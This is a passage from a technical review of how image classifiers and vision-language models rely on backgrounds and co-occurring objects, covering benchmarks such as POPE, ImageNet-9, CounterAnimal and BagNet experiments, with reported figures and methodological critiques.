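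Choosing the companion with the largest effect exaggerates the difference somewhat. If 32 companions had no real effect and each estimate had a random error of about 2 points, the largest estimate would still be around 4 points. Most of the differences in the table are well above that, and Hosseini and colleagues found they also exceeded a random baseline.

Missing labels are another concern, because some of the "false" reports may be correct. An unlabelled fire hydrant, for example, is more likely in a street than in a kitchen. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three COCO classes for this reason. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (*DASH*, 2025) checked 137 apparent false reports by the model PaliGemma on POPE, a popular yes-or-no benchmark built from COCO. The object was visible in 25.5% of the pictures, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

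Hosseini and colleagues also removed objects artificially. Multimodal models divide a picture into small tiles, and the researchers deleted the tiles that covered the object. Qwen2-VL then reported the missing object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with the companion and 15.1% of those without it. For photographs that had never contained the object, the rates were 13.5% and 1.8%. The researchers attribute the higher rates to the unfamiliar input, and the missing tiles may also reveal the object's outline, much as a black rectangle does. On either explanation, masked images don't reliably show how often a model makes this mistake on real photographs.

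Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Telling the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds increased false reports when the companion was present, from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking for a description of the picture first reduced false reports to between 4% and 8% for the three models tested, but Qwen2-VL and LLaVA then missed more of the objects that were present. The reliance on companions seems to begin before the language model is involved, since simple classifiers trained on the output of the image encoder alone also did worse when the usual companions were missing.

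Augustin and colleagues searched a collection of billions of web images for pictures that reliably make a model report an object that isn't there, using an object detector to exclude pictures that contained it. They found more than 950,000 across 380 kinds of object and three models. LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of lakes and waterfalls, and PaliGemma reported a fireboat where there was only a water cannon. Some mistakes had no obvious link to context, such as reporting leopards in pictures of beads. A false report therefore isn't proof of a context shortcut unless the rate of false reports falls when the suspected cue is absent.

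They built a benchmark from 1,341 of these images that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" to 76.7% of them, and three smaller open models to between 41% and 60%. The same open models were right on about 95 to 97% of the "no" questions in POPE. The questions in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also come from known failures, specifically mistakes by GPT-4o that the researchers traced to spurious cues. The best of 15 models answered only 35.0% of these questions correctly. These benchmarks help find weaknesses, but they greatly overstate how often a model fails on a typical photograph.

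### Measurements from 2026

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked models whether two absent objects were present in each of about 3,000 COCO photographs. One was chosen at random, and the other was the absent object that most often appears with the things in the picture. For a baseball game, these might be a statue and a baseball cap. InternVL3.5-8B correctly answered "no" to 94.1% of the questions about random objects but only 64.9% of those about likely ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 97.2% and 81.5%. Software identified the absent objects, and it is more likely to have missed a cap at a baseball game than a statue, so labelling errors may explain part of the difference.

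Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check every picture in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, erased a typical object from each and asked models whether it was there, in some versions after a misleading hint. We calculate from the published precision and recall that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly reported the erased object in 11 of 496 answers (2%), InternVL2.5-8B in 76 and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B in 307. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also had low error rates, and stronger hints had little effect on them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate was much higher, at 18.5%, in Khayatan and colleagues' test. Cleaner labels could explain some of the difference. The choice of objects could too, because the earlier test asked about the most likely companions among the objects that software judged absent.

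Current models do much worse when the missing thing is part of an object. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased expected parts, such as an aeroplane's engines, from 118 pictures and asked models whether the part was visible. All ten models recognised the part at least 93% of the time in the original pictures. In the edited ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported that it was missing 75.4% of the time, GPT-5.2 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 44.1%. Many of Claude's mistakes were cautious: it answered "visible but hard to see" 39.8% of the time and "clearly visible" only 16.1%. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not help. Guo and colleagues think a missing part is harder to detect than an object missing from its usual scene because bathrooms often lack a toothbrush, but aeroplanes rarely lack engines. By this reasoning, a missing boat is one of the easier cases,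 since an empty sea is not unusual.

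## Accuracy when the object is placed on a different background

A classifier that reports boats in pictures of empty sea may still recognise every real boat, whatever lies behind it. Researchers can check this by cutting an object out of its photograph and pasting it onto another scene. But a boat pasted onto a street is harder to recognise both because the street is the wrong context and because the pasted boat has rough edges and mismatched lighting.

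Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the two effects with a control. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class, and onto a background from a random class. Both pictures contain the cut-and-paste damage, so it largely cancels out when one compares them. The difference in accuracy is the *background gap*:

$$\text{gap}=P\big(f(o\oplus b_{\text{same}})=y\big)-P\big(f(o\oplus b_{\text{random}})=y\big)$$

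Here $o\oplus b$ is an object $o$ of class $y$ pasted onto background $b$, and $f$ is the classifier.

### The background gap on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. Each group has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures. A program called GrabCut finds the object's outline. To make a background without the object, they take the largest strip of the photograph outside the object's bounding box and repeat it to fill the box. They avoided filling the box with a neural network because it might have learned, for example, to put an insect on a flower.

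They tested networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and networks trained on every suitable ImageNet photograph from only the nine groups. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained each way.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
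| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The ImageNet network's accuracy falls 20 points when the object is placed on a random background. It falls 14 points in the control, where the new background suits the object, so the mismatch accounts for only the other 6.

The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across five trained on nine classes. In both groups, the least accurate network had the largest gap.

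The control isn't perfect. Pasting makes the object harder to recognise, so a network may rely on the background more than it would in an intact photograph. But a background class drawn at random from the nine will sometimes match the object's class, which makes the effect look smaller. When Xiao and colleagues always used a background from a wrong class, the nine-class ResNet-50 got 71.2% right, almost 19 points less than on backgrounds from the right class.

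The filled-in box can reveal the object's size, as a black rectangle can. To measure this, the researchers trained a network on objects against plain black, so it couldn't learn about backgrounds, and tested it on pictures with the object removed. It got about 23% right, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on random-class backgrounds got about 15%. The box therefore reveals some information about the class, which is one reason to compare two pictures that both contain the same object. Some of the problem could remain, since a background taken from the same class also has a filled-in box of a size typical for that class.

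### Why ImageNet training shrinks the gap

The two ResNet-50s are about equally accurate on random-class backgrounds, but the nine-class network is almost 8 points more accurate on backgrounds of the right class. The ImageNet network's gap is therefore smaller because a right background improves its accuracy less, not because it is more accurate on wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that ImageNet's finer classes force a network to rely on the object, because a forest doesn't help to tell one breed of bird from another. They took 144 ImageNet classes, 16 from each group, and trained networks to distinguish all 144 or various merged versions, down to the original nine. With all 144 classes the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine. The second was the amount of data, but using sixteen times as many training pictures hardly changed the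 gap. Training the network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input didn't help either, and they left the question open.

All of these experiments used photographs from the nine groups. ImageNet also has hundreds of other classes, including "lakeside" and "seashore", and a network trained to recognise lakesides learns that shores often have no birds. That would fit the improvement Neuhaus and colleagues found after pre-training with a class for bird feeders. Xiao and colleagues mention training data from other classes as a possible cause but do not test it.

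### The worst background and the typical one

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case measure, since one such background is enough for an object to count. If each of 200 backgrounds had an independent 1% chance of causing this error, at least one would do so for 87% of objects. On random backgrounds, the nine-class ResNet-50 still classified about three in four images correctly.

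Some backgrounds could mislead that network by themselves, though. On the most effective insect background, it classified 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, which chance errors can't explain.

Another widely quoted figure is that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer. This is the share of images that a network trained on the smaller version of the nine-class data classified correctly in the original but not with a random-class background. The comparison does not control for the effect of pasting the object onto a new background. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on backgrounds of the right class and 53.6% on random-class ones, so more than a third of the overall drop was unrelated to the background's class. The 35% is therefore better read as an upper estimate. The reverse case, in which the original background misled the network about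 an object it would otherwise have recognised, made up only about 3% of the images.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random-class backgrounds, it mostly stopped depending on the background. Its accuracy was 71.3% on backgrounds of the right class and 71.5% on random ones. Shown only the background, it was right about 15% of the time, compared with 41% for the network trained on original photographs.

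This network was also less accurate on original photographs, at 73.2% instead of 86.0%. A third network, trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the object's own class, reached 75.0%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on pasted pictures, and about 2 points from making the background uninformative.

### Newer models on the same pictures

More accurate ImageNet networks did better on every version of ImageNet-9, including the one with backgrounds alone, as in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues. But accuracy rose faster on pictures with mismatched backgrounds, so the gap tended to narrow.

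Results from 2025 continue this trend. CLIP models learn to match web images with their captions, and can classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large CLIP model correctly classified 91.9% of pictures with backgrounds from a random class. The paper gives no figure for backgrounds of the right class, so the gap in accuracy between the two is unknown.

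The researchers tried to remove the background by using segmentation software to divide each picture into regions, then giving CLIP one region at a time on plain grey. Accuracy on the random-class pictures rose to 95.2%. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. On the background portion of ImageNet-D, a much harder benchmark, overall accuracy rose from 17.6% to 68.0%.

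These figures are inflated because the program chose the region that scored highest for the correct class. When it chose without the label, accuracy on the random-class pictures was 88.6%, lower than with the background left in. Accuracy on ImageNet-D was still 60.4%, which suggests that backgrounds can badly mislead even a large CLIP model when the test is hard enough.

### Camera traps in new places

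Unedited photographs avoid the damage from pasting, but they differ in more than their backgrounds. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when something warm or moving passes by. Its background stays nearly constant, and no photographer frames each picture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 such pictures, showing 15 kinds of animal at 20 places in the American Southwest, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018).

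They trained an Inception v3 network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new places. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for pictures that contain an animal.

| Input | Familiar places | New places | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Animal cropped to its box | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |

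The error rate more than doubled in new places. One likely reason is that each place has its own mix of species. Suppose raccoons make up 70% of the pictures from one clearing. A network that recognises the clearing can label every picture from it "raccoon" and be right most of the time, but this shortcut doesn't work in a new place. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a shortage of familiar animals probably doesn't explain the increase.

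Cropping halves the percentage-point increase in error, but it also enlarges the animal, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubles at new locations. These locations also differ in camera, lighting, viewing angle and the plants in front of the animal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a classifier can fail outside its training locations, but weaker evidence that the background causes the failure.

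More pictures from the same places would not solve the problem. The network got 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% of cropped animals right in new places when trained on a quarter, half and all of the available pictures. Beery and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 times as many examples of an animal to reach a given error rate in new places as in familiar ones.

### Animals in common and uncommon surroundings

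Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, compared photographs of the same species against different backgrounds. They collected pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and sorted them by hand into backgrounds such as snow, grass and water. They then had one CLIP model classify the photographs. For each species, they kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst, provided the difference in accuracy was more than 5 points. The resulting test, *CounterAnimal*, has 7,174 photographs in common surroundings and 5,926 in uncommon ones, across 45 ImageNet classes.

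The model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. The next table gives overall accuracy in per cent for this model and some of the others. ViT models are vision transformers, and a smaller number after the slash means smaller tiles.

| Model | Training | Common | Uncommon | Drop (points) |
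|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | CLIP, LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Every model was less accurate when objects appeared in uncommon surroundings. CLIP models lost more accuracy than ImageNet models with the same architecture. Among the most accurate models of both kinds, the difference was only about 2 points.

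Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops in accuracy. More data alone made little difference. For the ViT-L/14 architecture, going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points, while training on the filtered DataComp set, with about a billion images, reduced it to 9.4.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training with captions makes a classifier more robust to background changes, since a caption can mention the background separately from the object. They used ColoredCOCO, where each of nine classes has its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. They fine-tuned CLIP with captions that named only the object, and with captions that named both the object and the colour. Neither kind of caption made the model noticeably more robust than ordinary training with class labels did.

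#### Whether the test is fair to CLIP

The selection biases the comparison against CLIP. Suppose a model recognises a species equally well on four backgrounds, but each measured accuracy has a random error of about 5 points because there are only about 75 photographs per background. The best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 10 points on average. The model used for the selection does have the largest drop by far, and Wang and colleagues left out its architecture and training data when they studied the effect of scale.

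CounterAnimal was deliberately built from the mistakes of CLIP models. Earlier robustness tests were built from the mistakes of ImageNet models, which may have made CLIP look better than it was. That is a reasonable objection to the earlier tests, but CounterAnimal has the same weakness in reverse. It can show that CLIP models do worse on certain combinations of animal and background, but not that they generally depend on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do.

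*From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP better than linear classifiers at telling real examples of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue, though CLIP did much worse on ambiguous words, such as "crane", and on writing in the picture. Fifty of the cues came from Neuhaus and colleagues' search of an ImageNet network and others from examining CLIP, so the test is more balanced than either of its predecessors.

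Researchers also dispute whether the background causes the drop. A vulture in a tree may be smaller, partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which should have closed the gap between common and uncommon surroundings if the background caused it. For a large CLIP model, the gap fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that the photographs taken in uncommon surroundings are harder to classify for reasons other than the background, by about 8 to 10 points.

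The estimate depends on how well the software cut out the animals, and an animal partly hidden by branches still has a broken outline on a grey background. In a second version, which marked the animal for the model but left the background visible, the gap fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This version is a weaker measure of the background's effect, because the model could still use the background. In the first test, the surroundings account for a little under half of the drop.

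*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also concludes that earlier work blamed the background for errors due more to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. It introduces a benchmark, COVAR, that varies these factors separately for each kind of object, and tests 18 CLIP models on it. An image-editing model produced the pictures, which again risks damaging the object, but according to the paper's supplement, people gave the edits an average score of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving it.

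Wang and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, giving them 20 possible answers per photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by 8.3 points in uncommon surroundings and LLaVA-1.5's by 10.0. These drops are smaller than those of many CLIP models, but LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 40.1% of the animals in common surroundings, so it lost a quarter of its correct answers. The paper's CLIP figures for this 20-answer test are identical to those for the 1,000-answer test, probably by mistake, so they can't be used for comparison.

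### Crops, weeds and the corners of photographs

In agriculture, a sprayer that recognises the soil instead of the weed will fail on another farm. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on each of eight collections of plant photographs. To test them, they cut five 20-by-20-pixel patches from each photograph, one from each corner and one from the centre, and enlarged them to the networks' usual input size. Most patches show little or nothing of the plant, so this test does not place the plant on a different background. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

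| Collection | Classes | Guessing | Whole photographs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 |
| Oxford 102 | 102 | 1.0 | 86.2 | 1.7 |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 |

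A network can score well on patches by always giving the most common answer. If 90% of the photographs in a collection show weeds, a network that labels everything "weed" is right 90% of the time without using the background. The first row therefore does not by itself show that the networks hardly need the plants.

To check for this, Dalal and colleagues repeated the test on the four collections with the largest margins, using equal numbers of photographs from each class. On DeepWeeds, accuracy on patches fell to about chance. On WeedCrop, two of the four networks scored almost exactly 50%, with precision averaging 25% over the two classes. A network that always gives the same answer would get these values, because its precision is 50% for one class and zero for the other. The other two networks stayed above chance.

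OpenSprayer, a set of pictures from a spraying platform, is the clearest case of reliance on context, because all four networks stayed well above 50% accuracy after balancing. Results for Cassava were mixed. Even in OpenSprayer, some patches may contain part of a weed, since the researchers cut them at fixed positions without checking their contents.

Low accuracy on patches doesn't rule out reliance on the background either, because enlarging a patch more than tenfold makes it blurry and unlike anything in the training data. Such a test can miss a lot of information in the background. For example, in 2022 Noyan trained a model on just eight background pixels from each photograph in PlantVillage, a collection of leaves photographed in a laboratory. The model identified the class 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. That result appears in the follow-up by Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi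 (November 2026), *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*.

The follow-up examines individual units inside the networks. For five of the collections, the researchers measured properties of each patch, such as edge strength or texture coarseness. They then searched for rules that predict when a unit responds strongly, such as when a patch's edge measurement falls in a certain range, and tested the rules on patches they had set aside. Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a type of measurement, 13,164 (27%) passed. The success rate was highest for edges (64.5%) and for Gabor filters (60.9%), which detect stripes of a given width and direction.

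Collections whose networks beat guessing on patches by a larger margin did not have a higher share of units with a confirmed rule. Sugarcane had the highest share, 40.5%, although its networks were only 8 points better than guessing. Cassava had the lowest, 19.2%, with a margin of 14 points. The comparison used the margins from before balancing, so WeedCrop counts as the most dependent on context at 41 points, even though two of its four networks gave the same answer for every patch.

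One would expect any convolutional network to have units that respond to edges, whether or not it uses the background to classify images. The researchers acknowledge that their rules don't establish which measurements influence the classification, and suggest testing this by altering the measured features in the pictures.

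## Whether the type of model explains the difference

Background-swap experiments have mostly compared deep networks with one another. Nobody seems to have tested a bag-of-words classifier and a deep network on the same swapped backgrounds, so the evidence for the 2016 claim about the two still comes from heatmaps.

If the type of model explains the difference, a bag-of-words classifier should rely more on context than a neural network that learns the same task from the same photographs. It should then lose more accuracy when objects are moved from backgrounds of their own class to random ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought the Fisher vector classifier uses context to make up for its lack of depth. They also thought a network benefits from learning many classes at once, because this favours combinations of natural features over low-level features such as copyright text. A filter for lettering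 helps a network recognise horses in PASCAL VOC but little else.

The types of model differ in whether they average their patches and in whether they learn their patch features from the labels. Either difference alone could affect the use of context.

### What else differed in 2016

The two models in the study differed in at least six other ways.

| Difference | Fisher vector classifier | Network | Likely effect on the ratios |
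|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | over a million ImageNet photographs | lowers the network's |
| Training photographs | 5,011 from VOC 2007 | 11,530 from VOC 2012 | raises the Fisher vector's |
| Input | up to 480 pixels, grey | 227 pixels, colour | unclear |
| Mean average precision | 60.0% | 72.1% | lowers the network's |
| LRP rule | epsilon rule, $\epsilon=100$ | epsilon or alpha-beta rule | probably lowers the network's |
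| Heatmap detail | relevance spread over patches | relevance for single pixels | raises the Fisher vector's slightly |

Pre-training is probably the most important factor. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had less than half the background gap of one trained on only nine classes. Of the other methods they compared, only training on random backgrounds reduced the gap more.

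**The training photographs** matter because the Fisher vector classifier learned from the same 2007 collection as the test photographs, so any quirk of that collection could help it. One such quirk is the copyright tag, which was documented well before the heatmaps exposed the classifier's reliance on it. In *What is the Spatial Extent of an Object?* (2009), Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha warned that two kinds of picture dominate the horse class: scenes from one jumping contest, and pictures by one photographer whose name appears on them in white letters. If the newer collection used to train the network has fewer such tags, learning them would have helped the network less, whatever its design.

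**Resolution** could make the network rely on shortcuts either less or more. In a photograph 500 pixels wide, letters 10 pixels high stay almost 10 pixels high for the Fisher vector classifier but shrink to about 5 for the network. The network may not have used the tag partly because the letters were barely legible at that size. Fine ripples also lose detail, but so do small boats, and a network that cannot detect the boat may rely more on the water. The network also receives colour, which makes sea and sky easier to recognise.

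Accuracy matters because a model that recognises the object needs context less. The difference in accuracy between Fisher vectors and networks seems to come mostly from the features. A table in *Fisher Kernel for Deep Neural Activations* (2014) gives 60.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007 for a Fisher vector built on SIFT and colour, and between 77.2% and 82.4% for six systems built on networks. *Encoding High Dimensional Local Features by Sparse Coding Based Fisher Vectors* (2014) computed a Fisher vector from a network's features instead, and reached 79.7% for boats and 87.1% for aeroplanes. Using a network's features for the whole photograph gave 82.0% and 88.5%, and a modified Fisher vector gave 83.7% and 89.5%. Averaging patches therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, when the patch features are good.

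**The LRP rule** can change the ratio by more than the average difference between the two models. Depending on the rule, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found between 40% and 54% of the 2016 network's positive relevance inside the boxes. If the boxes cover 32% of the picture, the average in that test, these shares correspond to ratios of

$$\frac{0.60/0.68}{0.40/0.32}\approx0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.46/0.68}{0.54/0.32}\approx0.40$$

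This conversion is rough, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Still, a change of 0.3 within one network is more than twice the 0.12 difference between the two models' mean ratios, but much less than the 0.80 difference for boats.

**Heatmap detail** matters least. Suppose a 500 by 375 pixel photograph contains a 300 by 200 pixel box, and all the relevant patches are 32 pixels wide and centred inside the box. Spreading relevance evenly over the patches puts about 7% of it outside the box. This raises the ratio from 0 to about 0.03, far too little to explain the result for boats.

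Most of these differences favour the network. Together they could explain the small average gap over the other classes, but probably not the gap for boats.

### Deeper networks and less context

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared three networks on ImageNet: the Caffe network, the slightly more accurate VGG-CNN-S, and GoogLeNet, which is much deeper. All three were trained on ImageNet, so pre-training cannot explain the differences between them. GoogLeNet had by far the lowest context scores. In a picture of a motor scooter, for instance, it responded least to the edge between dark trees and the sky.

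This fits the idea that depth reduces the use of context, but GoogLeNet was also the most accurate of the three networks and has different kinds of layers. The researchers used each network as it was and left the role of these layers to later work. The weaker response to the trees is also ambiguous. Some LRP rules highlight sharp edges regardless of the class being explained, so GoogLeNet may simply have had cleaner heatmaps.

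The boxes also make the context scores harder to compare. All three networks had higher context scores on ImageNet than the Caffe network had on PASCAL VOC, but the researchers found that many ImageNet boxes cover much less of the object. If a box covers a dog's head and chest but leaves out its back, a network that responds to the whole dog gets a higher context score than one that responds only to the face, though neither uses the surroundings.

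Later tests without heatmaps support the trend. Sehwag and colleagues found that stronger networks lose less accuracy when the background changes. But all of these comparisons are between deep networks. They suggest that a better network needs less context, but they don't show that a bag-of-words classifier needs more context than a network of the same accuracy.

The case for a difference in kind therefore depends on the classifier's design. Averaged patches cannot represent a boat's overall shape, beyond the rough position information that the stripes and quadrants add, so the classifier must use other evidence. That evidence could be the water, but it could also be a mast, a wheel or a patch of fur, which all belong to the object and are small enough to fit in a patch.

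### Bag-of-words classifiers that ignored the background

Researchers had tested this on earlier bag-of-words classifiers, with mixed results. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (2007), Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues used an early PASCAL collection with four classes: bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people. They used SIFT to describe distinctive spots in each photograph and summarised the descriptors in 40 clusters. They then separated the object descriptors from the background descriptors and replaced the latter with descriptors from other photographs or from a fixed camera pointed at trees and clouds.

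This experiment swapped backgrounds years before ImageNet-9. It exchanged descriptors rather than pixels, so it left no rough edges around the object. Classifiers trained on the original photographs did better when the researchers removed the background, and mostly did about as well or better with the fixed-camera background. A classifier that needed the street to recognise a car should have done worse in both cases.

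Motorbikes were an exception in one test set. Of the set's 216 motorbike pictures, 172 came from an older collection with almost empty backgrounds, so adding trees and clouds made them harder to classify.

Backgrounds from other photographs lowered performance a good deal, perhaps because they suggested the wrong class or because they added more varied clutter. Zhang and colleagues had no control with backgrounds from the object's own class, which would have separated the two explanations. They found that backgrounds alone were often enough to identify the class in one of their two test sets. Even so, adding background information to the object's own features did not improve recognition.

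In 2009, Uijlings and colleagues repeated part of this on all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. Their classifier used patches of only 8 by 8 pixels, about 8,000 per photograph, and counted how often each of 4,096 visual words occurred. They used the bounding boxes to separate object patches from context patches in both training and testing. The table gives average precision in per cent for some classes.

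| Class | All patches | Context only | Object only | Object and context, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 62.3 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 69.6 |
| Horse | 69.2 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 69.0 |
| Aeroplane | 70.2 | 52.2 | 75.2 | 80.2 |
| Chair | 44.9 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 51.4 |
| Car | 69.0 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Bicycle | 46.2 | 17.8 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 46.1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 58.4 |

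The classifier did worse without context only on boats and horses. On boats, a classifier given no boat patches did almost as well as one given only boat patches. For cars and bicycles, accuracy rose by 12 to 16 points when the surroundings were removed. The comparison slightly overstates how useful the object is on its own, because the corners of a bounding box often contain water or sky, and because no real classifier knows in advance where the object is.

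Each of these classifiers learned from a different set of patches, so the table shows how useful each set can be. To see what an ordinary classifier uses, the researchers trained one on all patches and tested it on object patches alone. Its mean average precision fell by 5 points, but average precision stayed the same or improved for bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people, the four classes in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore seems right for their classes but does not extend to most of the others.

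Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha (2011), in *The Visual Extent of an Object*, examined a stronger classifier on the 2010 collection. They divided each visual word's contribution to the score equally among the places where the word occurred, a simpler method that gives a map much like an LRP heatmap. In boat photographs, the water and sky raised the "boat" score overall, and the horizon did so consistently. Ropes and masts also raised it, but hulls lowered it strongly, and the boat as a whole lowered it. The Fisher vector heatmaps for boats therefore agree with an earlier result from a different classifier, method and collection.

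The same paper shows how much this varies by class. Ranking photographs using only the contributions from inside the box barely reduced performance for eight classes: bicycles, cars, motorbikes, dogs, people, potted plants, dining tables and televisions. The classifier had learned to ignore the surroundings for these classes. In the 2016 study, the Fisher vector's ratio is low for six of the eight, but about 0.5 for dining tables and potted plants. Either the two classifiers treat these two classes differently, or the ratio is a poor guide to which parts of an image a classifier needs.

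One mechanism in the paper does support the argument that the model's design explains the difference. Fewer than 2% of the visual words had more than a 75% chance of coming from an object, so almost none were specific to objects. A classifier that relies on these words has trouble distinguishing a patch of the boat from a patch of something behind it. Giving the classifier the object's location, and counting the words from the object and its surroundings separately, raised mean average precision from 54% to 68%. Once the classifier had the location, the surroundings added little for most classes.

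The result also changed with the amount of data. With 4,998 training photographs, the surroundings mattered more than the object only for boats and bottles. With 964, the same was true of cows, sofas, birds and chairs. Uijlings and colleagues concluded that the appearance of a context is simpler to learn than that of an object. The smaller collection also had exact object outlines, which keep surrounding water out of the object region, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change. But if a bag-of-words classifier uses more context when it has fewer training photographs, part of the 2016 difference may arise because one classifier had 5,011 and the other had more than a million.

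### BagNets

A *BagNet* is a deep network that works like a bag-of-words classifier. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from a ResNet-50 by replacing most of the filters that cover 3 by 3 positions with filters that cover only one. This limits each unit in the top layer to a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network scores each patch $p_i$ for every class, and the score for the photograph is the average:

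$$f_c(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_c(p_i)$$

Here $e_c(p_i)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $i$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The positions of the patches don't affect the result. A BagNet therefore averages over patches, as the Fisher vector does, but it learns its patch features from the labels.

The network's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide. The second result is about the same as that of AlexNet, the close relative of the Caffe network. Earlier bag-of-words methods had reached about 75%. So a model can match the accuracy of a network like the one in the 2016 study without any information about overall shape. This weakens the explanation that the 2016 network's advantage came from modelling the exact outline of a sheep, though the network may still have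 used the outline.

Brendel and Bethge also found that ordinary networks behave somewhat like BagNets:

- The class scores of VGG-16, a standard network, had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet.
- VGG-16 still reached 79.4% on pictures whose parts an algorithm had scrambled into a texture, compared with 90.1% on the originals.
- Masking two parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart affected VGG-16's score almost as if each had its own separate effect. The parts interacted more in deeper networks.
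- Masking the 100 small squares that the 33-pixel BagNet rated highest, about an eighth of the picture, lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.29. Choosing the squares by LRP on ResNet-50 itself, with the epsilon rule, lowered it only to 0.55.

The last result suggests that both kinds of model depend on many of the same regions. If one relied on water and the other on hulls, a BagNet's heatmap should be a poor guide to which regions matter for ResNet-50. But ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, and both models could rely on that object while differing in how much they use the rest of the image.

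Brendel and Bethge gave examples of how BagNets use backgrounds, but did not measure how accuracy changes with the background. The BagNets mostly made little use of the forest behind a deer. They often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something green, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch.

A model that averages evidence over patches cannot count water for less when no boat is present, because the evidence in each patch is independent of the others. Suppose 15% of the patches in a photograph show a boat, with evidence of 10 each, and 85% show water, with evidence of 2 each. The score is $1.5+1.7=3.2$. A photograph of only water scores 2. An ordinary network could learn to count water only alongside a hull, but doing so would barely reduce its training error if few training photographs showed empty sea.

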